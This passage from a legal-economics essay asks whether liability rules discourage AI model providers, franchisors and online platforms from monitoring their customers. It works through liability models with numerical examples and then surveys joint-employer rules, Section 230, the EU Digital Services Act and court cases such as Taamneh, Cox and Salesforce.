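The result for strict liability is encouraging, but it has the same limit as Sykes's argument. In these models, a firm uses information to choose its precautions, but the information never helps a claimant prove that the firm should pay. If claimants could use the information that way, even a firm that had to pay for every accident traced to it would have a reason to avoid collecting information.

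### Customers who harm other people

The studies above concern a firm's own activities or the people who work for it. Hay and Spier (2005) study a situation closer to the provider's in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*. They ask who should pay when someone buys a product, such as a gun or a lawnmower, and hurts a third party with it.

In Hay and Spier's model, both the manufacturer and the customer can spend money to reduce the chance of harm. If customers can pay for the harm they do, the best rule makes only them liable. They will then be careful, pay extra for safe products, and buy no more than they should. If customers can't pay in full, Hay and Spier recommend residual liability, in which the customer pays as much as he can and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the chatbot case, the deployer would pay $150,000 and the provider $2.85 million.

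Residual liability doesn't fully prevent carelessness by a customer with little to lose, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to make the product safer and raises the product's price to cover the expected harm.

That higher price can do damage when customers differ. Hay and Spier give an example of a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other causes $300 of harm and values the product at $310.01. If the manufacturer isn't liable, competition brings the price down to $10 and everybody buys. The total benefits exceed the total costs, including the harm, by about $296.

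If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, it must spread the $300 over 100 customers and charge each of them $13. The 99 harmless customers then leave, because the price is a cent more than the product is worth to them. Only the dangerous customer remains, so the manufacturer must charge $310. That customer still buys, and the net benefit falls from about $296 to one cent.

The example depends on the manufacturer being unable to tell its customers apart. Hay and Spier also assume that manufacturers typically can't control how customers use a product after the sale, whereas employers can supervise and dismiss their workers. Both assumptions are reasonable for lawnmowers, but an API provider can see some of what its customers do and can cut them off. If the manufacturer in the example could identify the dangerous customer for less than $2.99 per customer, it could refuse him or charge him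 separately and keep the other 99. Residual liability would then give it a strong reason to monitor, as long as monitoring didn't increase what it owed.

Differences in customers' wealth cause another problem. Customers who can pay for their own accidents don't want to pay a price that also covers accidents caused by others. In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers respond by selling these customers products with more safety features than are worth the cost.

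The model also leaves out legal costs and assumes that victims automatically get compensation. It has only one manufacturer, which makes it hard to say where liability should stop. Hay and Spier mention the Oklahoma City bombing, for which Timothy McVeigh loaded fertiliser and diesel fuel into a rented truck. They ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all be responsible for the 168 deaths, and leave the question open.

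### Four rules, one provider

Kraakman credits the general form of the problem to a 1994 article by Arlen on corporate crime. Monitoring reduces what a firm expects to pay by making wrongdoing less likely, but increases it by making the firm more likely to be liable for the wrongdoing that still happens. If the second effect is large enough, the firm may not monitor at all. Kraakman adds that the same reasoning applies to civil liability for wrongs that are hard to detect.

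A calculation shows how large the second effect has to be. Suppose a deployer's app may cause harm H of $1,000,000. The probability of harm in a year is p₀ = 0.02 if the provider doesn't monitor and p₁ = 0.01 if it does. Monitoring costs c = $4,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so society gains $6,000.

The provider cares about its own bill. Let q₀ be the chance that it has to pay for the harm if it didn't monitor, and q₁ the chance if it did. Its expected cost is Hp₀q₀ without monitoring and c + Hp₁q₁ with it. The provider therefore monitors when

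c < H(p₀q₀ − p₁q₁).

| Rule | q₀ | q₁ | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability triggered by supervision | 0.1 | 0.8 | $2,000 | $12,000 | No |
| No liability | 0 | 0 | $0 | $4,000 | No |
| Full liability either way | 1 | 1 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Complete defence for monitoring | 1 | 0 | $20,000 | $4,000 | Yes |

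Under the first rule, monitoring halves the chance of harm but makes the provider eight times as likely to pay if harm occurs. Its expected liability would rise from $2,000 to $8,000, so it wouldn't monitor even if monitoring were free. With no liability, the provider still wouldn't monitor, but only because monitoring is an expense. It therefore has a stronger reason to avoid monitoring under the first rule.

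Under full liability, the provider monitors because it receives the whole $10,000 benefit. Liability doesn't have to be certain for this to work, but it has to be likely enough. If the provider's chance of paying is q whether or not it monitors, monitoring saves it $10,000 × q, which exceeds the $4,000 cost only when q is above 0.4. At q = 0.3, monitoring doesn't raise the provider's chance of being held liable, but the provider would spend $4,000 to save $3,000. Removing only the penalty for monitoring may therefore leave its decision unchanged.

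A complete defence also encourages monitoring only if providers that don't monitor are held liable often enough. With these numbers, the provider monitors only if q₀ is greater than 0.2 + 0.5q₁. Even if monitoring brings q₁ down to zero, q₀ has to be above 0.2. Suppose lawmakers gave monitoring providers a complete defence but left q₀ at 0.1, as under the first rule. The defence would save a provider $2,000, but monitoring would cost $4,000, so it still wouldn't monitor. Anyone proposing a safe harbour for model providers needs to ask how often a provider that doesn't monitor its customers would lose in court.

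A complete defence can also be too generous. When q₀ is 1, the provider would spend up to $20,000 on monitoring that prevents only $10,000 of harm, because monitoring also frees it from liability for the accidents that still happen. Victims of those accidents can collect only from the deployer, which may have no money. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020) supports such a defence in criminal law for companies that can show they monitored their employees with proper care. Its argument is based on the idea that criminal liability requires blame, and it accepts that compensation is a central purpose of civil liability. The case for a complete defence is therefore weaker when an injured cyclist sues for damages.

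The formula also depends on what counts as supervision. A provider's contract may let it inspect and suspend deployers. If a court looks only at this right to control, q₀ may equal q₁, and the provider then has good reason to use its powers if their shared value, q, is above 0.4. But the provider could also lower q by deleting those powers from the contract, as a franchisor could.

### What the numbers leave out

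A provider may lose business after a well-publicised accident even if it owes nothing in court. If each accident costs it R in lost business, monitoring saves it an extra 0.01 × R. The provider would then monitor if R exceeded $400,000 with no liability, or $1 million under supervision-triggered liability. This assumes that the public blames the provider equally in both cases, which is doubtful. People might think worse of a company that left forty warnings unopened than of one that never had any.

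A provider's reputation also affects whether deployers believe it will monitor them, and that belief alone may make them behave. Kraakman reports an argument he made with Arlen in 1997 that threats to monitor may not be believable under strict vicarious liability. Once a threat has influenced deployers' behavior, actually monitoring them only adds costs and legal risk for the provider, and deployers who suspect this will ignore the threat. This is less of a problem for a firm known for carrying out its threats.

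Some customers may leave if the provider reads their users' conversations, and the lost profit is part of the cost of monitoring. Under full liability, monitoring leaves the provider in the example $6,000 better off, so it would stop monitoring if it lost more than that in profit from customers who left. Under a complete defence, it could lose up to $16,000 in profit and still prefer to monitor.

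False alarms are harder to include because other people bear much of the loss. The provider pays staff to review harmless conversations, but if it wrongly closes a deployer's account, the deployer and its users lose too. Under full liability, the provider still faces $10,000 of expected liability for a monitored app. If it earns $8,000 a year from the app, it would rather close the account. It might do so on weak evidence, even if the app is worth far more than $10,000 to its users and the deployer can't raise the money to pay more.

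Finally, a provider may monitor only for show. Suppose a useless programme costs $500 and leaves the chance of harm at 2 per cent. If it earns the complete defence, the provider will choose it over real monitoring at $4,000. To prevent this, courts would have to recognise the programme as useless in more than 17.5 per cent of cases, since each percentage point of detection adds $200 to the provider's expected bill. It isn't obvious that they would. *Organizational Misconduct* observes that American courts and agencies typically judge an organisation's care by whether it had internal compliance structures "ostensibly designed" to detect and discourage misconduct. Under full liability, no one has to judge the programme's quality. The provider pays for every accident anyway, so it gains nothing by spending $500 on a useless programme.

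## Have franchisors and similar firms in fact held back?

If supervision can make a franchisor liable, we would expect franchisors to supervise less when that liability grows. American labour law provides a rough test, because since 2015 federal officials have repeatedly changed how much control makes one company legally responsible for another's workers.

Two firms are joint employers when both are legally responsible as employers of the same workers. A franchisor that jointly employs a franchisee's cooks may have to bargain with their union and may be liable for unfair labour practices against them. Whether the franchisor is also liable when a franchisee's delivery driver hits a motorcyclist is a separate question. Both questions depend partly on how much control the franchisor has over the franchisee, so a franchisor worried about either has a reason to limit that control.

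### A labour rule that kept changing

For about thirty years, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces federal law on unions, treated a company as a joint employer of another firm's workers only if it controlled them directly. The NLRB dropped that requirement in August 2015, in a case about a recycling plant where Browning-Ferris Industries used workers from a staffing firm. After that, indirect control could count, and so could a contractual power the company had never used. The case did not involve a franchisor, but franchise contracts contain many such powers.

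| Standard | Which control counts | Does an unused power count? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 2015 | Direct control | No | Ended with *Browning-Ferris* |
| *Browning-Ferris* (2015) | Direct or indirect | Yes | Gave way to the 2020 rule |
| 2020 rule | Substantial, direct control over matters such as pay, hiring and supervision | Only as support for other evidence | In force |
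| 2023 rule | Direct or indirect, including over health and safety | Yes | Never took effect; a Texas court struck it down in March 2024 |

The 2020 rule is fairly lenient toward a company that only monitors. The NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) restored the rule's text, under which a company doesn't control dismissals by reporting a worker's misconduct to his employer or by expressing a low opinion of him. It does exercise control if it instructs another firm's employees how to do their work. The 2023 rule would have been stricter about safety supervision. Oxford Economics' *Potential Consequences of the NLRB Joint Employer Rule* (2023) explains that the 2023 rule added workplace health and safety to the matters that counted toward joint-employer status, so even an unused right to enforce a safety rule could have helped make a franchisor a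 joint employer.

The law is still not quite settled. In February 2026 the NLRB found Browning-Ferris to be a joint employer under the 2015 test, because an appeals court had told it to use that test in the original case (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Browning-Ferris Saga Returns With Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). A union has also asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the 2020 rule. Its main argument is that the rule lets a company reserve sweeping powers over workers, never use them, and so avoid any duty to bargain (Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal, *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the rule, listed the case as pending in March. The NLRB seems unlikely to return to the broader 2015 test soon. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360 expected the board to start rethinking union-friendly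 precedents (*Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*).

For testing the theory, the useful years are those just after 2015, when franchisors faced more liability for control than they had before.

### What franchise companies reported

Most of the evidence that franchisors withdrew help in those years comes from the industry's own trade body, the International Franchise Association. The association and Ronald Bird, an economist at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, interviewed 77 franchise executives, owners and observers, typically for about an hour. According to Oxford Economics, 71 of the 77 reported "defensive distancing", meaning that franchisors had pulled back from their franchisees to avoid liability.

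MHL News reported that some franchisors had stopped training their franchisees' employees because it might look like control. Others paid outside firms to do the training and gave them no input or direction. One franchisor estimated that this raised its training costs by 300 to 400 per cent.

The International Franchise Association (2019) put the cost of the 2015 standard at $33.3 billion a year. According to Restaurant Business, it stressed that all of this went towards reducing the chance of a lawsuit and none towards complying with the standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used Bird's survey to tell the NLRB that the cost was at least $17.2 billion. Bird estimated lost output at 2.6 to 4.9 per cent, and the two dollar figures appear to come from the ends of that range.

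Shierholz, Schmitt and McNicholas (2019), in *EPI comments re the joint-employer standard*, criticized nearly every part of this work. They wrote for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that wanted the NLRB to keep the 2015 standard, so they weren't neutral either, but their objections to the method are hard to answer. The interviewers spoke only to members of an association campaigning against the standard, and didn't disclose how they chose the interviewees. Only 54 of the 77 interviewees gave answers that Bird could use for his cost estimate. The interviewers also asked franchisees how much extra royalty they would pay to get back "the valuable services" they said they had lost, and the word "valuable" encourages a high answer.

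Bird presented his lower figure as an allowance for problems like these, since it was the bottom of a 99.9 per cent confidence interval. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for interviewing the wrong people or asking them a leading question.

Shierholz and her colleagues argued less convincingly that the 2015 decision had done no real damage. They pointed out that franchise employment grew by 11.1 per cent between 2014 and 2017, compared with 6.0 per cent in other private businesses. This makes a $33 billion loss harder to believe, but a chain can open new shops while training its franchisees' staff less. They also argued that a franchisor worried about liability could keep providing its services and have the franchisee promise to cover any extra liability. That works only if the franchisee can pay, and Sykes noted that firms rarely pursue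 such claims.

The dollar figures therefore deserve little weight, but the examples deserve more, because paying four or five times as much for training is a costly way to avoid the appearance of control. Some franchisors plausibly did this, but the survey can't show how many.

Franchisors did have reason to worry about joint-employer cases. Oxford Economics searched the NLRB's records and found that such cases involving franchises averaged 1.4 a month in the ten years before July 2014, 7.0 a month from then until September 2018, and 1.6 a month afterwards. These counts come from public records, which makes them better evidence than the interviews. But the 2015 decision can't explain the whole rise. The middle period starts thirteen months before the decision, on the day the NLRB's general counsel announced that he had authorised 43 complaints against McDonald's. Joint-employer cases of all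 kinds had also been climbing steeply since 2012. Seven cases a month is also few for an industry with more than 790,000 outlets. The International Franchise Association (2023) cited a different figure, a 93 per cent increase in lawsuits.

The association also paid for the Oxford Economics report, and put the firm's questions about the proposed 2023 rule into its annual survey of franchisees. Only 21 per cent of respondents expected less support from their franchisor, though most should have if franchisors simply pull back when liability rises. Another 22 per cent expected their franchisor to take more control, 20 per cent expected no change, and 38 per cent didn't know. Among owners of five or more outlets, who may know their franchisors better, 31 per cent expected more control and 27 per cent expected less support.

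This split makes sense, because the 2023 rule would have counted even unused powers against a franchisor, giving it a reason either to use them or to give them up. But the franchisees were guessing how franchisors would react to a rule that never took effect. Either answer also helped the association's campaign, since 74 per cent of franchisees were highly concerned about tighter control and 55 per cent about reduced support.

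### What the contracts contain

In *What Do Franchisees Do?*, Callaci (2021) recorded the vertical restraints in 530 franchise contracts. These are terms that let a firm at one level of a supply chain restrict a firm at another, for example by fixing its prices or choosing its suppliers. He found that these terms leave franchisees little to adjust except labour, so franchisees make their profit by keeping wages down and working their staff hard. Franchisors can therefore shape working conditions without employing the workers, because they monitor the franchisees who monitor them.

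Callaci is chief economist at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Callaci names three funders: the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the Data & Society Research Institute and the Center for Engaged Scholarship.

Griffith came to a similar view, first alone in 2019 and later with Elmore. Callaci describes their evidence as 44 franchise contracts and the documents from two large joint-employer cases against franchisors. Elmore and Griffith point to the restrictions in the contracts and to franchisors' continuing monitoring, communications and evaluations. Griffith's 2019 article emphasised franchisors' control over the supervisors who run each shift.

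Franchisors keep a great deal of control despite the legal risk, which seems to count against the theory that liability discourages control. But the risk may be too small to change much. Elmore and Griffith report in *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* that joint-employer claims against franchisors usually fail, even when the franchisor is substantially involved in running the shops. A franchisor that expects to win has little reason to give up control.

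Monitoring also pays for itself in ways that have nothing to do with accidents or labour law. Callaci (2018), in *Franchising as Power-Biased Organizational Change*, an earlier version of the same research, notes that franchisors send secret shoppers and watch franchisees' tills through real-time sales systems. His model gives the franchisor's profit as

π = s[y(ne) − n(m + w)],

where n is the number of franchisees, e is the effort each one makes, y is the revenue this produces, m is the cost of monitoring each franchisee, w is each outlet's operating cost, and s is the franchisor's share of the profits. More monitoring makes franchisees work harder, because a franchisee who slacks may lose the franchise. The franchisor therefore keeps spending on monitoring until the last dollar brings in just one more dollar of revenue.

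The equation has no term for liability, but adding one would reduce monitoring. Suppose the franchisor keeps half the profits, and each extra dollar of monitoring adds 20 cents to what it expects to pay in court. It will now stop when another dollar of monitoring brings in less than $1.40. It may still monitor a lot, so extensive control in franchise contracts is compatible with the theory. Callaci's results concern how much power the contracts give franchisors, but a proper test of the theory would compare the same chains' contracts before and after 2015.

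Ji and Weil (2015) instead compared outcomes and found, as Callaci reports, that franchised outlets break wage and hour laws more often than outlets the parent company owns. This fits the theory, because a company is liable as the employer for violations at its own outlets but can usually leave liability at franchised outlets with the franchisee. But Ji and Weil attribute the gap partly to the franchisee's own incentives, since a franchisee keeps most of what it saves by underpaying staff and a salaried manager doesn't. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from franchisors avoiding oversight rather than from franchisees having more to gain by breaking the law.

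Companies outside franchising can also affect other firms' workers from a distance. Callaci cites a 2018 study by Wilmers, which found that large buyers cause their suppliers to pay lower wages. A buyer can do that through the price it offers, without creating manuals or carrying out inspections that a court could examine.

### What lawyers tell franchisors to avoid

Legal advice is more direct evidence of how liability affects supervision, because lawyers write it for the people who draft the contracts. Grueneberg, Schneiderman and Chiu (2016) went through a typical franchise agreement clause by clause in *Drafting Franchise Agreements After Patterson v. Domino's*, written after Domino's won its sexual harassment case in California. Their firm had represented Domino's in that appeal.

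Some of their advice is only about wording. They recommend calling the operations manual a "Brand Standards Manual" and not describing it in the contract as a guide to daily operations, since courts accept standards that protect a brand more readily than instructions for running a shop each day. Their sample clause still lets the franchisor change the manual at any time and requires the franchisee to follow every standard marked as mandatory.

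Other advice would change what franchisors do. Under this advice, they should train owners and senior managers but leave ordinary staff to the franchisee. Their field representatives should only make suggestions, should speak only to the franchisee or its senior managers, and should never imply that a franchisee could lose the franchise by ignoring a suggestion. The safest approach to personnel questions is "complete detachment", so a franchisor asked how to handle a harassment complaint should refer the franchisee to its own lawyer or adviser.

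Grueneberg and colleagues suggest that franchisors pass complaints about how a shop treated a customer back to the franchisee, but warn that a customer who gets no help may blame the brand. They also report that some franchisors were considering removing everything about employees from their manuals, and that others had started approving outside human resources companies to advise franchisees.

The same lawyers found that franchisors can monitor franchisees more freely than they can instruct them. They discuss *Ochoa v. McDonald's Corp.* (2015), in which workers at a franchised restaurant sued over their pay. McDonald's sent mystery shoppers and consultants to its franchisees and offered them software that flagged possible breaches of labour law. A federal court in California held that "mere monitoring" of customer service was not control over employees. It accepted the software too, because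 McDonald's used it only to monitor the restaurants and couldn't use it to set wages or hours. The workers could still pursue a claim that McDonald's had appeared to be their employer.

Later advice is similar. When the NLRB issued its 2023 rule, the law firm Haynes Boone suggested that a franchisor might respond by stepping back further from overseeing its franchisees. In 2026, Eskenazi and colleagues told franchisors to make sure that franchisees keep direct control of hiring, scheduling, wages and discipline, and that manuals and agreements reflect this. This advice doesn't show how many clients followed it. But because lawyers on the franchisors' side recommend detachment so openly, the franchisors who told Bird that they had withdrawn training are easier to believe.

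### Less control, new wording or poorer partners

A franchisor can respond to liability by giving up control, by keeping control but describing it differently, or by leaving risky work to firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. The evidence is strongest for rewording. The lawyers explicitly recommend it, it costs almost nothing, and it fits with Callaci's finding that franchisors keep the powers that matter to their profits. Franchisors also seem to have given up some real control, mainly over training and personnel matters, where they had the least to lose and the labour rules applied most directly.

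There is much less evidence that franchisors did what Arlen and MacLeod's argument would predict and turned to partners who can't pay judgments. The franchisors who outsourced training handed over supervision but left the risky work where it was. Callaci cites a 1994 study by Kaufmann and Lafontaine which found that McDonald's deliberately chose franchisees without much wealth. Such franchisees also can't pay large judgments, but he attributes the choice to discipline, since people who depend on the restaurant for their living have the most to lose if McDonald's ends the franchise. McDonald's was also doing this long before the rules changed in 2015.

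None of this evidence measures safety monitoring directly. The industry surveys cover training and support, the contract studies cover franchisors' power over franchisees and their workers, and Ji and Weil study pay. To test whether liability makes franchisors less careful about safety, a researcher would need to count something like kitchen inspections or vehicle checks before and after a change in the law.

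The drafting advice does show how a franchisor might hold back on safety. Grueneberg and colleagues warn that the more safety measures a franchisor requires, the more it exposes itself to claims. Their sample safety clause makes the franchisee "solely responsible" for all safety concerns about the premises and vehicles. Yet their sample clause on the look of the shop obliges the franchisee to follow any safety procedures the franchisor prescribes. A franchisor that used both clauses could still set safety procedures while denying responsibility for safety.

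They also describe a 2015 Texas case, *Domino's Pizza, L.L.C. v. Reddy*, about a death and injuries caused by a franchisee's delivery driver. Domino's required inspections of delivery vehicles, but it didn't specify how to do them, carry them out itself or receive the results. The court held that Domino's wasn't vicariously liable. A franchisor that copied this arrangement would require inspections but wouldn't learn when a car failed one.

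In April, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) proposed removing part of this disincentive. Certain agreements on health, safety and legal compliance would no longer count when officials decide whether a firm is a joint employer under three federal employment laws. Examples include anti-harassment policies, background checks and workplace safety protocols. The department believes the change would make beneficial business practices more common. The proposal would not protect a franchisor from a lawsuit over a crash, because those claims generally come under state law.

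## When does knowing about a customer's wrongdoing create liability?

A company that gives up all control over a customer may still know what the customer is doing. How much that knowledge affects its liability depends on the kind of claim. In American defamation law, knowledge briefly mattered so much that an online service was less likely to be held liable if it never looked at what its users wrote.

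### CompuServe and Prodigy

The online service CompuServe carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville, which another firm wrote. Cubby, which had a competing product, sued CompuServe for defamation over statements in the newsletter. Defamation law holds a publisher, such as a newspaper, responsible for everything it prints, but a distributor, such as a bookshop, only for what it knew or had reason to know about. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor. According to the digest in Internet Library, the court thought CompuServe had no more editorial control over Rumorville than a library or newsstand would have, and couldn't feasibly examine every publication it carried. The claim failed because Cubby had no evidence that CompuServe knew or should have known about the statements.

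Prodigy, a rival service, ran its message boards more strictly, with content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage sued Prodigy over anonymous posts on its finance board. A New York state court held that Prodigy was a publisher, even though its moderation, as Internet Library observes, came nowhere near covering every message. The judge agreed with the CompuServe decision but held that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to greater liability (text reproduced in Issues in Internet Law).

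The judge considered whether his ruling would make online services stop moderating. He thought it would not necessarily do so, because customers might pay enough for a well-moderated board to cover the service's extra legal risk. That is possible, but it relies on customers to offset a penalty the court had just created.

Congress removed the penalty the following year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects good-faith decisions to take down objectionable material. Keller (2023) explains in *The long reach of Taamneh* that the drafters wanted to end the "moderator's dilemma", in which a platform wants to moderate but fears that doing so will make it liable. Keller, who was a lawyer at Google until 2015, adds that the dilemma survives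 where Section 230 doesn't apply, as in copyright and federal criminal law.

Section 230's protection is also unconditional, so a service keeps it even if it is told about unlawful content and decides to do nothing (Wilman, 2021, *The EU's system of knowledge-based liability for hosting service providers*). The law therefore gives a service little legal reason to moderate, although it stops moderation from creating liability. It is a doubtful defence for a company whose own model generated the harmful text, since it covers only information from somebody else.

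### What Europe protects, and what it leaves exposed

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host loses its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't quickly remove it, a rule kept from the E-Commerce Directive. A host can also lose the protection by playing an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it.

Wilman describes how the EU's Court of Justice decided, in a case about eBay, when an online marketplace is neutral. An online marketplace stays neutral if it stores sellers' offers, sets the terms of its service, charges for it and gives customers general information. It stops being neutral if it promotes particular offers or helps a seller improve their presentation. In a later ruling about YouTube, the Court suggested that a platform does not automatically lose its neutrality by indexing videos, making them searchable and recommending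 them. Wilman concludes that there are few clear-cut rules.

Some of the reasoning resembles franchise law. The recitals to the Act, in the text issued by the Council of the European Union, suggest that a marketplace may be controlling its traders if it sets their prices. Under a rule close to apparent agency, a marketplace can also lose protection if its design leads consumers to believe that it supplied the information itself, even if it didn't.

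Article 7 of the Act addresses the fear that searching for illegal content would itself count as an active role. A host doesn't lose its protection solely because it investigates voluntarily, "in good faith and in a diligent manner" (quoted in Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025, *EU Digital Law. Art 7 DSA Voluntary own-initiative investigations and legal compliance*). Under the recitals, a diligent search is proportionate and non-discriminatory, and any automated tools should make as few errors as possible.

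A host can still be liable for illegal content it finds through its own investigations, despite Article 7. The recitals list these investigations among the ways a host can gain actual knowledge, and once it has that knowledge it must act quickly. Suppose a marketplace searches its listings, finds 200 illegal ones, removes 190 the same day and leaves ten in a queue for a month. It has probably lost its protection for those ten, although the search itself is not a reason to remove its protection for everything else on the site. If it had never searched, it would normally have kept its protection for all 200 until someone reported them.

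The remaining risk is limited, because a general awareness that some users break the law doesn't count as actual knowledge, and a host that loses the protection is liable only if some other EU or national law makes it liable. Searching therefore adds little risk for a host with enough staff to deal promptly with what it finds. The risk is greater for a host that can afford software to find problems but not people to resolve them.

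Such a host might delete everything its software flags. Keller cites economic modelling by James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang on how platforms respond to different liability rules. She explains that when liability depends on knowledge, some platforms avoid looking, and others remove anything slightly suspicious that their employees notice. For a deployer, the equivalent of deleting a post could be closing an account.

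### Knowing about a terrorist and a pirate

Section 230 and Article 7 are defences, so they matter only if the claimant has a good claim. Two recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions make such claims harder to bring against a company that only knew about its customer's wrongdoing.

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes a company liable if it aids and abets an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they played some role in the Islamic State's activities, but had not shown that they consciously took part in the attack. Under this test,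 a claimant with weak evidence of knowledge needs strong evidence of assistance, and vice versa. The family mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, but it could identify no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illicit ends.

The family also alleged that Google had reviewed and approved Islamic State videos before sharing advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The Court rejected this claim because the complaint gave no details of the money, the accounts or the videos. The Court left open the possibility that reviewing content could help establish liability.

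The Court repeatedly described the platforms as passive and indifferent, and Keller notes in Lawfare that it never mentioned their practice of removing posts and banning users. She thinks future claimants may use this omission to argue that the platforms won because they were passive, and that a company that moderates deserves less protection. She doesn't believe the decision supports that argument, but a cautious company might still moderate less to avoid litigating it.

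The second decision concerned music piracy. Copyright owners sent the internet provider Cox repeated notices that particular subscribers were downloading music illegally, and Cox kept many of them connected. A jury awarded the owners $1 billion. Lower courts had generally held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the verdict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), supplying a service to a known infringer is not enough for liability under the new rule. The claimant must prove intent, and can do so only by showing that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

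All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson thought the rule was too broad. Congress had offered internet companies a safe harbour from copyright claims if, among other things, they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that internet providers no longer face any realistic risk of this kind of liability, and so have little reason to comply. The majority answered that a safe harbour is only a defence and creates no liability of its own. That is legally correct, but it doesn't answer her point about incentives. After *Cox*, an internet provider can read every infringement notice without becoming liable for what it learns, but it can also ignore them all.

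*Cox* interprets copyright law and *Taamneh* a terrorism statute, so neither would decide a negligence claim by the injured cyclist. *Cox* also left vicarious copyright liability in place, under which a company may be liable for infringement it doesn't know about if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Cox defeated that claim in the lower court because it charged subscribers a flat monthly fee regardless of what they did online. A company that charges per request might have more trouble making that argument.

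### A software supplier that should have known

In 2016 a 13-year-old girl, identified in court papers as G.G., ran away from home. A trafficker advertised her on Backpage, a classified-ads website that earned more than 99 per cent of its revenue from "adult" ads. G.G. and her mother sued Salesforce, which had been selling customer-management software to Backpage since 2013.

The plaintiffs in *G.G. and Deanna Rose v. Salesforce.com, Inc* relied on a federal statute that applies to anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a "venture" that they "knew or should have known" had engaged in sex trafficking. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Seventh Circuit revived it. Judge Hamilton (2023) wrote for two of the three judges. At that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true.

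Hamilton found two grounds for thinking that Salesforce should have known. First, Salesforce's hometown newspaper, the San Francisco Chronicle, had published at least 400 prominent articles about Backpage between 2009 and 2017. Second, Salesforce had allegedly consulted Backpage at least five times about its needs and adapted the software to them, and part of the work required Salesforce to analyse information about Backpage's customers.

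Salesforce's close relationship with its customer also helped to show that it had taken part in the venture. Hamilton assumed that selling standard software, like selling furniture or delivering pizza, would not be enough to count as taking part. He distinguished *Taamneh* because the platforms in that case had only arm's-length relationships with their users. A supplier that studies its customer to serve it better therefore gives a claimant evidence on both points.

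Salesforce argued that it could be liable only if it knew about G.G. in particular. Hamilton replied that a company could then "bury its head in the sand" by working only with high-level data. He compared such a company to a taxi firm that knows it carries trafficking victims but keeps its drivers from seeing who is in the back. Under Salesforce's rule, the larger the trafficking business, the harder it would be for any one victim to sue.

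Judge Kirsch, dissenting, thought the statute required Salesforce to have at least constructive knowledge of the crime against G.G. herself. He warned that under the majority's reading, nearly every company that had done regular, personalised business with Backpage after the accusations became public could be liable.

The case then went back to the trial court, which refused to dismiss it in January 2026. Goldman, in *Salesforce Still Can’t Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims*, reports that the court distinguished Salesforce's years of tailored help from occasional technical support, and that Salesforce had earned $1.4 million from Backpage. He objects that suppliers must now judge whether their customers are breaking the law, often with little information. He notes that courts had consistently found Backpage not liable for other people's advertisements during the years when Salesforce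 was working for it. His objection is fair when a customer's conduct is ambiguous, but it is weaker for Backpage, which, as the complaint alleged, every state governor had publicly identified as a trafficking website.

### Hotel brands

Victims have also used this statute to sue hotel franchisors over trafficking at franchised hotels. They cite the franchisor's supervision of its hotels as evidence of both knowledge and control.

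In *Doe #1 v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), the victims alleged that the franchisors had investigated individual hotels, read online reviews that mentioned prostitution, and controlled the training of managers and staff. The Eleventh Circuit ruled for the franchisors. As Hamilton describes the decision, these facts did not show that the franchisors had joined a common undertaking with the traffickers or with the people at the hotels who broke the law. The result might have been different if the victims had described the venture as the business of running hotels instead of as sex trafficking.

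Other franchisors have won on the question of what they knew or should have known. In a case against Choice Hotels, a New York federal court held that general awareness of trafficking at budget hotels was not enough, because "should have known" means more than "might have been able to guess". Another court, in Georgia, held that customers' complaints about prostitution did not by themselves show that the franchisors, as distinct from their franchisees, should have known about trafficking.

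In *M.A. v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts* (2019), by contrast, a federal court in Ohio let a trafficking victim's claims proceed, partly because the hotel chains had allegedly known that trafficking was common at their hotels and failed to train staff adequately to prevent it. Claimants in these cases also argue that franchisees are the brand's agents, and cite standard training, inspections and central booking systems as evidence that the brand controls its franchisees.

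Training, incident reports and access to data can all be evidence against the brand, though a claim may still fail. Making training compulsory helps to show control, but not providing it may help to show negligence. Incident reports are riskier for a brand than training, because a report about a particular hotel gives the brand the specific knowledge it lacked in the New York case. Under a "should have known" rule, however, a brand that refuses to collect reports can still lose if the signs were obvious enough.

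### Promising to check

A defendant can be liable for negligent undertaking without having known about the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard illustration in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a tug allegedly ran aground because a lighthouse had gone dark. The Coast Guard had no duty to provide a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the lamp working or warn them that it was out.

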